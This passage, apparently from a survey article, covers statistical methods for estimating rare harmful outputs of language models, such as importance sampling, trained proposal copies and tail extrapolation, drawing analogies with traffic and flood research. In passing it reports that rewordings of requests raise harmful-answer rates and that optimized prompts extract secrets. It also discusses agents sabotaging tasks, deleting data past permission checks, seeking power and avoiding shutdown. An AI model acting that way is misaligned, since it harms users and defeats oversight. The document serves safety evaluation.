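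The altered model should misbehave often, but in the same ways as the original. Shifting the activations more strongly produces harmful answers more often, but those answers become less like the original's and the weights become more uneven. The researchers limit this by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original model take over after the first part of an answer. From then on, each token has the same probability under the proposal as under the original model, so the weight stops changing. They chose these settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for every request.

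The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match naive estimates from 10,000 samples. The researchers found similar reductions for two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. The advantage was clearest where the fault was rarest. For harmful answers with a probability near 1 in 10,000, about 500 samples were enough. But 10,000 naive samples contain only one such answer on average, a relative error of about 100%, so agreement at that rate shows only that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

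### What 10,000 samples can confirm

Some of the published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. If a tester sampled 10,000 naive answers to that request and found none harmful, the tester could conclude only that the probability of a harmful answer is probably below 3 in 10,000, a limit 60 million times the estimate. The tester would need about 200 billion naive answers to expect a single harmful one.

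The comparison with naive sampling also excluded every request for which none of the 10,000 naive answers was harmful. About 85 of the 313 requests remained for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The method's accuracy on the excluded requests, where the probabilities are smallest, is unknown.

A tiny estimate may also be much too low. It means that the original model would almost never write the harmful answers sampled from the altered model, but the original may give harmful answers in other ways. For example, the altered model might agree to a request immediately, while the original occasionally gives the same help after a long disclaimer. If the sample contains no harmful answers that follow a disclaimer, the estimate leaves them out, just as a proposal centered at 5 left out failures below −5. An estimate of 5 in a trillion is therefore best treated as "too low for this test to measure".

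### Small changes in wording

Ordinary rewording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the rewording that raised it most. For the same request, Phi-4's rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

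The researchers confirmed the high end of the estimates by naive sampling, using 100 requests and 100 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when they used the rewording of each request with the highest estimate. The low end is less certain. If none of 10,000 naively sampled answers to the original wording was harmful, the rise to 28% is at least about 900-fold, but nobody has confirmed the 2-million-fold rise that the estimates imply. Some rewordings were also milder than the original or left out part of it, so the models may have been responding partly to a less objectionable request.

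Even so, a clean test of one wording is weak evidence about the same request in other words. Suppose users are equally likely to choose the original wording or any of its 25 rewordings. One rewording has a 28% chance of producing a harmful answer, which alone would raise the average chance to at least 1.1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

### Training a copy to produce the rare event

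Shifting activations requires examples of the bad behavior, which may not exist. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal without such examples. They start with a copy of the model and run 300 rounds of the first three steps below.

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy to increase a surrogate, which is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. At the same time, penalize the copy for giving next tokens different probabilities than the original does.
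3. Check how uneven the importance weights are, and strengthen the penalty if they are too uneven.
4. After the last round, stop training, draw new outputs from the copy, and reweight them to estimate the probability.

The penalty is there because making the event common is only half the task. Let *r* be the share of the copy's outputs that contain the event. Let *d* measure how unevenly the copy has amplified the different ways the event can occur, with zero meaning that it has amplified them all equally. Then

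relative error = √((1 − *r* + *d*)/(*rn*))

If a quarter of 128 outputs contain the event and *d* is zero, the relative error is 15%. If *d* is 9, which matches the unevenness the researchers aimed for in training, the error is 55%. If the copy has almost stopped producing the event in one of the main ways the original does, *d* can be enormous, and the sample probably won't show that it is.

#### Checking probabilities of one in a billion

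Yang and colleagues tested the method mostly on harmless events, such as a particular token appearing in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. They chose these events because there is an easier way to estimate their true probability. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including those it does not choose. The researchers had the original model write ordinary stories, added up the target token's probability at each step until the token appeared, and averaged the totals. This average is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears, even if it never appears in the sampled stories. About a million stories gave a reference value for a one-in-a-billion event with a relative error of 1.3%.

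One token had a probability of about 1 in 69 million. It appeared in 26% of the trained copy's outputs, and the researchers' final estimate of its probability was 1 in 78 million. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs, they needed about 1,100 samples from the copy to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million samples for naive sampling. Including training, their method took less than 1/800 of the computing time of naive sampling for events this rare at all three output lengths.

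The estimates still have considerable error. With 128 samples, the range that contained 95% of them extended on average about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, in either direction from the truth. For example, if a failure has a true probability of 1 in 100 million and a service handles a billion conversations a day, the failure occurs about 10 times a day, but estimates could range from 0.6 to 160. That is accurate enough to distinguish this failure from one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but not from one with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

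The models were also small. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, and the version of Google's Gemma 2 tested has about 2.6 billion. For 10-token outputs, Gemma needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy. Estimates for one token with a probability near 1 in 10 billion varied widely and were systematically too low.

Single tokens also make the search unusually easy, because the surrogate can be the token's probability. When the event required three tokens in any order, the largest saving after accounting for training was 11-fold, although these events were less rare. Each event needs its own trained copy of the model. For 10-token outputs, training one copy took as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs, so naive sampling is faster for events common enough to measure with that many outputs.

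### Sampling only from the original model

Other methods leave the model unchanged and choose which of its outputs to develop further. Dorman and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores outputs through a long series of small changes. They cut a finished text at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version using a rule that favors higher scores. They run this process with increasingly strong preferences for high scores, then combine the results using a formula from computational chemistry that removes the effect of those preferences.

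Dorman and colleagues tested this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produced text with a very high reading-age score. With a similar number of generated tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. They had no independent values to check their estimates against. When they ran the chains twice as long, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100%, so they consider them reliable only to the right order of magnitude.

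Yang and colleagues later tried the method on five of their token events, with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. It estimated a probability of 1 in 1,600 to within 3%, and one of 1 in 87,000 to within about 35%. It found no cases of the three rarer events, the most likely of which had a probability of 1 in 560,000. Chains can fail in this way and still pass the standard check for whether they have run long enough. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and kept its settings fixed, and tuning the settings for each event might give better results.

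Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a form of splitting in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers in parallel and give each an equal share of the total probability as its weight. At intervals, they group similar partial answers. They copy answers in small groups and drop some in crowded ones, then divide each group's total weight equally among its members. If a group with a total weight of 0.002 ends up with 100 answers, each has a weight of 0.00002. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful answers to estimate the probability of a harmful answer.

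Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the researchers group the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested a small story model on a toxic ending with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient as naive sampling, and grouping by a toxicity score was 0.38 times as efficient. The best version grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations and later ones by the toxicity score. It was 2.16 times as efficient as naive sampling, but the standard deviation between runs was still 1.6 times the true rate.

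The average estimates from the three versions that used activations were within about 4% of the reference value. The reference value came from about a million direct samples, only 13 of which had toxic endings, so its relative error is about 28% and the close agreement is partly luck.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful answer with probabilities of 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%. Their estimates from 1,024 samples varied between runs by 20%, 20% and 27% of these probabilities. Naive sampling with the same number of samples would have relative errors of about 16%, 19% and 62%, so their method seems to have a clear benefit only for the rarest kind. They also report that their method was more accurate than that of Angell and colleagues in all three cases, based on five runs each.

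Leaving the model unchanged lets testers reuse their samples if they later broaden the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from their original samples were within 15% of the new rate. Estimates from samples drawn with Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the original, narrower event.

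### Estimates over random prompts

Outside testers often cannot see a model's internal activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and responses. It uses a small helper model's representation of its vocabulary to convert 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. Subset simulation can then change the numbers slightly and keep the prompts that produce longer or more repetitive responses.

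With 3,700 queries, the researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, wrote more than 20,000 tokens in response to about 1 in 3,000 such prompts. Naive sampling with as many queries would find about one case on average. They estimated a rate of 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest effort. Both models sampled their answers at random, so these estimates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the answers. The open models in the study always gave their most likely output.

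RARETRAP's estimates, averaged over five runs, agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where the researchers compared them. The researchers don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS applies splitting in activation space, so it needs access to the model's internals. Some of its estimates were more than a thousand times too low.

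| Method | What varies | Access needed | Rarity reached | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted activations (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | Model internals | About 1 in 10,000 checked, though some estimates are far smaller | 10,000 direct samples per request |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | Model weights, with training | About 1 in a billion | Token probabilities added up over about a million outputs |
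| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs | Text only, if testers can restart from a partial answer | 1 in 87,000 checked, no cases found at 1 in 560,000 | Yang and colleagues' reference values |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Outputs | Internal activations | About 1 in 80,000 | About a million direct samples, with 13 cases |
| RARETRAP | Inputs, and outputs for commercial models | Text only | Estimates down to about 1 in 4,300 | Direct sampling in four settings |
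| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Internal activations | 1 in a billion | About 4.3 billion direct runs per input type |

The checks at rates of one in a billion all involve single tokens in small models. For harmful answers from models with several billion parameters, the checks only go down to about one in 10,000, a rate that a large developer can already measure by naive sampling.

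### Long tasks make the weights unstable

Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens, but an AI agent can write many thousands during one task. Importance weights become more uneven with every altered token, as they do with every altered decision in traffic. If each token raises the average squared weight by 1%, the average grows 1.6-fold after 50 tokens, about 21,000-fold after 1,000, and about 10⁴³-fold after 10,000, at which point the estimate is useless.

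Angell and colleagues stop this growth by returning to the original model after the first part of an answer. This works best when the opening words largely determine whether the model will refuse. But an agent might decide to sabotage a task after hours of ordinary work. A tester would then want to alter the sampling only at the few moments when sabotage is possible, as Feng and colleagues did with dangerous maneuvers in traffic. To do that, the tester would first have to recognize those moments.

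Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to models that reason before answering and to longer conversations, but have not tested either extension. The weight would have to include every token of the reasoning, even if the grader reads only the final answer. In a conversation, a simulated user could respond to both versions of the model in the same way, so the user's words would not affect the weight. The estimate would still depend on how realistic the simulated user was. An altered agent is also deliberately made more dangerous than the original, so testers would have to isolate it carefully from real systems.

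### Failures that do not come in degrees

Splitting avoids unstable weights because every output comes from the original model. But it relies on a graded score, which is hard to find when the failure either happens or doesn't, as with "the agent deleted important data". The ideal score would be the probability that an unfinished output will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens. At the start of the output, this score is the same probability that the tester wants to estimate.

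Testers therefore need a surrogate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions, then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could reward any attempt to issue that command, even without elevated permissions. This would waste some samples but should still include the real failures. A surrogate that is too narrow is more harmful. If it recognizes only one command, the altered agent may rarely destroy data by other means, such as overwriting files, so the estimate will probably miss those failures.

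The researchers tested this by training a copy of the model to produce one token and then using it to estimate related events. The error grew when the event also allowed other tokens, and when it required additional ones. Even a relevant score can be a poor guide to which partial outputs to keep. When Yang and colleagues used their surrogate to choose which partial outputs to copy, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling, because the copies soon came from just a few promising partial outputs.

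### When the grader's errors outnumber the failures

All these methods estimate how often an output meets the tester's definition of the event. For a token, a program can check that perfectly. For harmful behavior, the definition in practice is "the grader flags it". If *p* is the true rate, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

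Suppose 1 in a million outputs is harmful, and the grader catches every harmful output but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 101 per million, roughly a hundred times the true rate. It would rise only to 102 per million if the true rate doubled, and fall only to 100.5 if the grader missed half the harmful outputs. Almost all flagged outputs are false alarms, so a more efficient sampling method would only measure the false alarm rate more precisely.

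A developer would have to measure *f* to subtract the expected false alarms. Measuring it to within 1% would take about 100 million outputs known to be harmless, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the true rate.

Importance sampling can hide the grader's errors from a tester who runs it only once. Suppose half of an altered model's outputs are harmful and the other half are ordinary, with a weight of about 2. In 95% of samples of 1,000 outputs, the grader mistakenly flags none of the roughly 500 ordinary ones, and the estimate is close to the truth. In the other 5%, a single false alarm adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 2,000 times too high. The average estimate across samples is still 101 per million.

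Because of this concentration, people can check the flagged outputs by hand. In this example they would read about 500, starting with the most heavily weighted. With naive sampling, they would have to read about 100 false alarms for every real case. Manual review helps only if people can recognize the behavior, which is doubtful for strategic deception. To find failures that the grader missed, they would also have to read the unflagged outputs.

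A search for high scores may also find outputs that score high only because the score is flawed. Dorman and colleagues found that many of the texts with extreme reading-age scores were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which their formula treated as very long words. A search guided by a harmfulness grader could likewise collect nonsense that the grader misclassifies as dangerous advice. In their tests for sycophancy and invented facts, Angell and colleagues guarded against this by counting only answers that the grader also rated coherent.

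### The assumed distribution of prompts

The overall rate of a behavior in use depends on how often users send each prompt, so even a perfect estimate for one prompt does not establish it. In the RARETRAP results, changing the helper model, and therefore the mix of random prompts, lowered the estimated probability that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano would give an overlong response from 54.5% to 0.9%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes its results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. The prompts come from a formula and may not resemble what people would type.

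A developer could draw prompts from records of real use, but at 1,000 samples per prompt, even 10 million samples would cover only 10,000 prompts. The developer would probably miss a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 of real prompts, even if it triggers the behavior every time. Importance sampling is more useful when many prompts each carry a tiny risk. Applying its results to untested prompts requires extrapolation.

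## Extrapolating from near misses and mild cases to severe ones

A tester who never observes a failure may still observe near misses. Engineers who design flood walls often have only this kind of evidence. A town may want a wall that can hold back the flood expected once in 1,000 years but have only 100 years of records. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses such records to estimate the probability of events more extreme than any yet observed.

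### Three ways a record can continue

The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, even if the individual measurements don't. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest of many measurements. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest measurement approaches one of three shapes as the number of measurements grows.

- Gumbel: each tenfold increase in rarity adds about the same height.
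- Fréchet: each tenfold increase adds more height than the one before.
- Reverse Weibull: each tenfold increase adds less, and the heights approach a limit.

Suppose a river reaches 4 meters once in 10 years and 5 meters once in 100 years. All three shapes fit these two figures but give different forecasts.

| Shape | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
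|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 7 m |
| Fréchet | 4 m | 5 m | 6.3 m | 7.8 m |
| Reverse Weibull | 4 m | 5 m | 5.5 m | 5.8 m |

Engineers can estimate the shape of the distribution's tail from the highest floods on record, but there are few of those, so the estimate is uncertain. The method also assumes that future floods will have the same causes as past ones. If every recorded flood came from heavy rain, the record contains no information about floods caused by an upstream dam failure.

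### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers can use the same reasoning to estimate crashes from near misses. Suppose cameras at an intersection measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a gap of zero is a crash. The gap is under 1.5 seconds in 1 crossing in 100, under 1 second in 1 in 1,000, and under half a second in 1 in 10,000. Each half-second reduction makes the event ten times rarer, so extending that pattern to zero predicts a crash in 1 crossing in 100,000.

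Near misses supply data much faster than crashes do. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses records from 100 cars that volunteers drove for about 2 million miles in and around Washington, DC. It defines a near crash as an event in which the driver avoids a crash by a quick maneuver, such as braking or swerving. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 68 crashes and 760 near crashes. Those counts would give a relative error of about 12% for the crash rate and 4% for the near-crash rate.

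In simulated tests of driverless cars, near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). In the 100-car data, the ratio was only 11 to 1. The ratio evidently depends on the drivers, the setting and the definition of a near miss, so researchers cannot estimate crashes by dividing the number of near misses by a standard figure. The Michigan researchers used near misses to train driverless cars, not to estimate crash rates, and the training improved safety performance by 90% in their tests.

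The method's main weakness is that near misses are the cases in which somebody reacted in time, so they provide little evidence about crashes in which a driver was asleep and never braked. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that models have to learn to predict crashes from near misses because crashes are so rare and random, but it warns that models built on substitute measures of danger fail on rare events unlike those in their data.

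To validate the method, researchers could estimate an intersection's crash rate from near misses alone, then compare the estimate with the actual crash record. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a related comparison for a simulated roundabout. The simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This supports the simulation but does not test extrapolation from near misses, because the simulation generated crashes directly. Researchers could easily run that test in an accurate simulation by using only the simulated near misses to predict the simulated crash rate.

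### Measuring how close a model came

The gap between two cars shows how close they came to colliding, but a language model's refusal has no obvious equivalent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a harmful answer. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance is closer to failure than one with a 1 in a million chance, even though a single sample from each will almost certainly be a refusal.

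Their method has five steps.

1. Draw a test set of queries, such as 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query. Importance sampling could make this cheaper.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*:

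ln(share of queries) = *a* × score + *b*

5. Extend the line to the score that only 1 query in *n* reaches:

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. The equation printed in the paper has the wrong sign for *b*, which makes a large difference. To convert the forecast back to a probability, the tester calculates e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))).

Suppose the riskiest 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* is 13.8 at the first threshold and 9.2 at the second. This tenfold step divides −ln *p* by 1.5, and on a straight line every further tenfold step does the same.

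| Rarity of the query | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The formula gives the same result. These two points give *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5, so *Q*(100,000) ≈ −1.41, which converts to 1.7%. Reversing the sign of *b* would change the forecast to 99.6%.

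The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%, however far the tester extends the line. Using a straight line assumes the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and they present it as an intuition, not a proof.

A developer can also use the line to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during deployment. This chance depends on all the queries, not just the worst one. If 100,000 queries follow the line in the example and each receives one answer, the chance is about one in eight, even though the typical worst query has a risk of only about 1.7%.

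### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of these worst-query tests. It was too low in 34% of them, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In tests that used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

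The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same tests, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the typical error by a factor of about five.

These results also depend on what the researchers counted as harm. They used three proxies.

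- The probability of one specific sentence containing harmful information. The worst-query results above use this proxy, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This would matter mainly if an attacker could write the start of the model's answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but an answer can contain the word without being useful to an attacker.

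With the third proxy, the average error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was only a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test set was the worst of all gave an error of about a factor of three. However, the researchers usually sampled 100 answers per query, so they could not measure probabilities between zero and 1%. Forecasts between 1% and 100% have little room to be wrong by orders of magnitude. The tests also covered at most 10,000 queries.

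The researchers then gave Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, using up to 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up the model for a particular job). Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability of the bad choice, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases where forecasts matter most, when no system prompt in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not. The errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

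The forecasts were more useful for some comparisons. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether they would find a riskier query by spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

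All these tests extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use extends it by six. Jones and colleagues suggest that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on the plot, but the additional queries may include kinds that their tests could not contain. For example, a kind that makes up 1 in 10 million queries would probably be missing from a check on 90,000 but would appear about 100 times in a billion.

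### Why forecasts are usually too high but sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the method mathematically and found that it overpredicts in typical conditions, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The ten highest scores are scattered by chance, and this scatter makes the fitted line too shallow. A shallower line reaches the target rarity at a higher score, so the forecast is too high.

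The bias grows as the forecast extends further. If the true worst query among 100,000 has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, as in the example, the average score forecast from 1,000 queries corresponds to about 4.4%. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but a developer who relied on the forecast might delay a model unnecessarily.

The shape of the tail can increase or reverse the bias. If the scores have an upper limit, the line runs past it and the forecast is too high. If the scores have a heavy tail, such as a Fréchet tail, the forecast can be too low.

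The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a separate, rare kind of failure. Suppose an unusual kind of query makes up a share *ε* of use. The chance that it is missing from *m* test queries but appears among *N* queries in use is

(1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*]

If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing a kind of query that will almost certainly appear among 100,000. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so the line describes only ordinary queries.

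Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with their password game, in which a few prompts are optimized to extract a secret word. For one password, the line predicted that the worst prompt would have about a 35% chance of extracting it, but the true figure was about 93%. Adjusting forecasts by their average past error cannot reliably fix this, because two test sets can produce the same line while missing very different failures.

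A proposed remedy is to train the model so that its highest test scores predict the worst scores in a larger set. In early attempts, training often made the model more predictable by making it fail more, so the researchers blocked any change that would raise a risk score. The squared error of the forecasts then fell about 60-fold for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold in three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. The training examples included the same kind of optimized attack as the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that training would help against an attack nobody has anticipated.

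### A check on real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. Some scores, such as the length of a reply, came directly from the conversations. For others, they used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to calculate how probable a reply was or how likely the next reply was to begin with an offensive word.

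The table expresses the average forecast errors as if they came from extending a straight line to the wrong number of conversations. A value of 2 means that the forecast would have been correct for a set of conversations twice as large. The method's built-in bias alone would give a value of 2.2.

| Score | Equivalent error in the size of the set |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text | 12 times too large |
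| Length of the reply | 6 times too large |
| Average improbability per token | 2.3 times too large |
| Chance of an offensive first word | 1.4 times too large |
| Total improbability of the reply | About half the true size |

The forecasts were therefore too high on average for four of the five scores. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute much of this to upper limits on toxicity, length and the chance of an offensive first word, which the straight line does not account for. The exception was the total improbability of a reply, for which individual forecasts varied enormously in both directions.

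This is encouraging, because the first four scores showed no sign of the hidden failures that make forecasts too low. But none of the five scores measures a dangerous behavior. A very long or offensive reply is much more common than help with a weapon, and may have different causes. The researchers also drew the small and large samples from the same collection, so the check could not show how the forecasts hold up when people change how they use a model.

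### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers have tested whether an AI model can learn about severe events from milder ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the forecasting model FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version without any samples that had very low air pressure in the tropics, which roughly meant excluding every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then used it to forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest category.

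The model failed. Its storms stopped strengthening near the limit of its training data, and none reached the lowest pressures of the real storms. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm stronger than any in the model's tropical training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the version trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause of the failure.

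The failure would have been hard to notice from ordinary test results, because the model forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the version trained on everything. A monitor for AI misbehavior that has learned only from mild cases could likewise have good average accuracy but give the most serious cases low scores.

Sun and colleagues also found that the model could learn about severe storms from similar storms elsewhere. When they removed strong cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, though less well than a version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their air pressure was just as low. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by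 condensing water.

The later study *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. Two AI models forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead, although the highest 12-hour average for that area in their training data was 33. The researchers found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the training data, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain the models without those storms, which would have been a stronger test.

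Newer models have improved, but severe storms remain difficult. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three newer models on 178 cyclones. The best model predicted storm positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also outperforms specialized systems at predicting storm strength. Its developers trained it on a dedicated database of cyclones, so its success is not evidence that a model can predict severe storms without severe examples in its training data.

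These experiments test what a neural network learns, whereas Jones and colleagues fit a line to measured probabilities. Both approaches depend on severe cases arising in the same way as the cases already observed.

### When mild and severe cases share a cause

Mild cases are most closely linked to severe ones when they are the same behavior at a lower probability. Jones and colleagues measure this kind of link, since a query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and a query with a 10% chance can both lead to the same answer. Extrapolating from small lies to sabotage is much less secure because they are different acts, and a model that often flatters users may have no tendency to sabotage.

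The same harmful answer can have several causes. One query may succeed because it presents the request as fiction, and another because it contains a string of characters optimized to defeat the model's training. A developer can read the ten highest-scoring queries to see whether they work the same way. If they do, the forecast covers that kind of query, and other known kinds need their own test sets and forecasts.

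The developer can also imitate the cyclone experiment by removing the most dangerous known kind of query from the test set and checking whether a forecast from the remaining queries would have predicted its risk. A wrong forecast would show that the milder queries are a poor guide to the severe ones, but an accurate forecast would be weaker evidence that they are a good guide, because an unknown kind of failure might still have a different cause.

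Some near misses are actions that a safeguard stopped, such as forbidden payments by an AI agent that a permission check blocked. The developer can learn from the blocked attempts how often the agent tries to make these payments, but still has to estimate separately how often the check fails.

Some dangerous behaviors may have no mild form that a test could measure. A model that misbehaves only when it recognizes a real opportunity could have a negligible elicitation probability on every test query and a high one on a few queries in deployment. Similarly, a river's records of ordinary rain floods don't show how large a flood would be if a weak dam upstream failed. More test queries of the same kind would make the forecast more precise but no more likely to account for the failure.

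## Using expert judgment when data run out

When there are no failures to count and no near misses to extrapolate from, a decision-maker can still ask experts. Structured elicitation is a family of methods for collecting their judgments as numbers, with recorded reasons that others can check. The RAND Corporation developed one of the first, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that one assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over multiple years.

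### Turning opinions into a probability

Most of these methods follow similar steps.

1. Break the event into parts that experts can judge. For an AI agent to destroy a customer's data, for example, it must try to, the permission check must fail, and no backup must survive. If experts put these chances at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 10 million.
2. Ask for quantiles. For each uncertain quantity, the expert gives one value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance, and another with a 95% chance. The lowest and highest values form a 90% interval.
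3. Let the experts see one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own.
4. Combine the final answers.

Experts must estimate each probability in the product assuming that the earlier parts have already happened. An agent capable enough to attempt the deletion may also be good at getting past the permission check. If the check fails half the time against such an agent, the result rises 50-fold to 1 in 200,000. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that most current risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified because an AI model's capabilities tend to improve together.

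The way analysts combine experts' answers matters most when probabilities are tiny. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 in 10,000. Averaging the ends of experts' intervals can produce a range that they all consider unlikely. For example, intervals of 1% to 3% and 11% to 13% average to 6% to 8%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that intervals combined this way failed a statistical test of accuracy in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions keeps both possibilities in the result.

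### Cooke's classical model

Some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, measures this by asking experts questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

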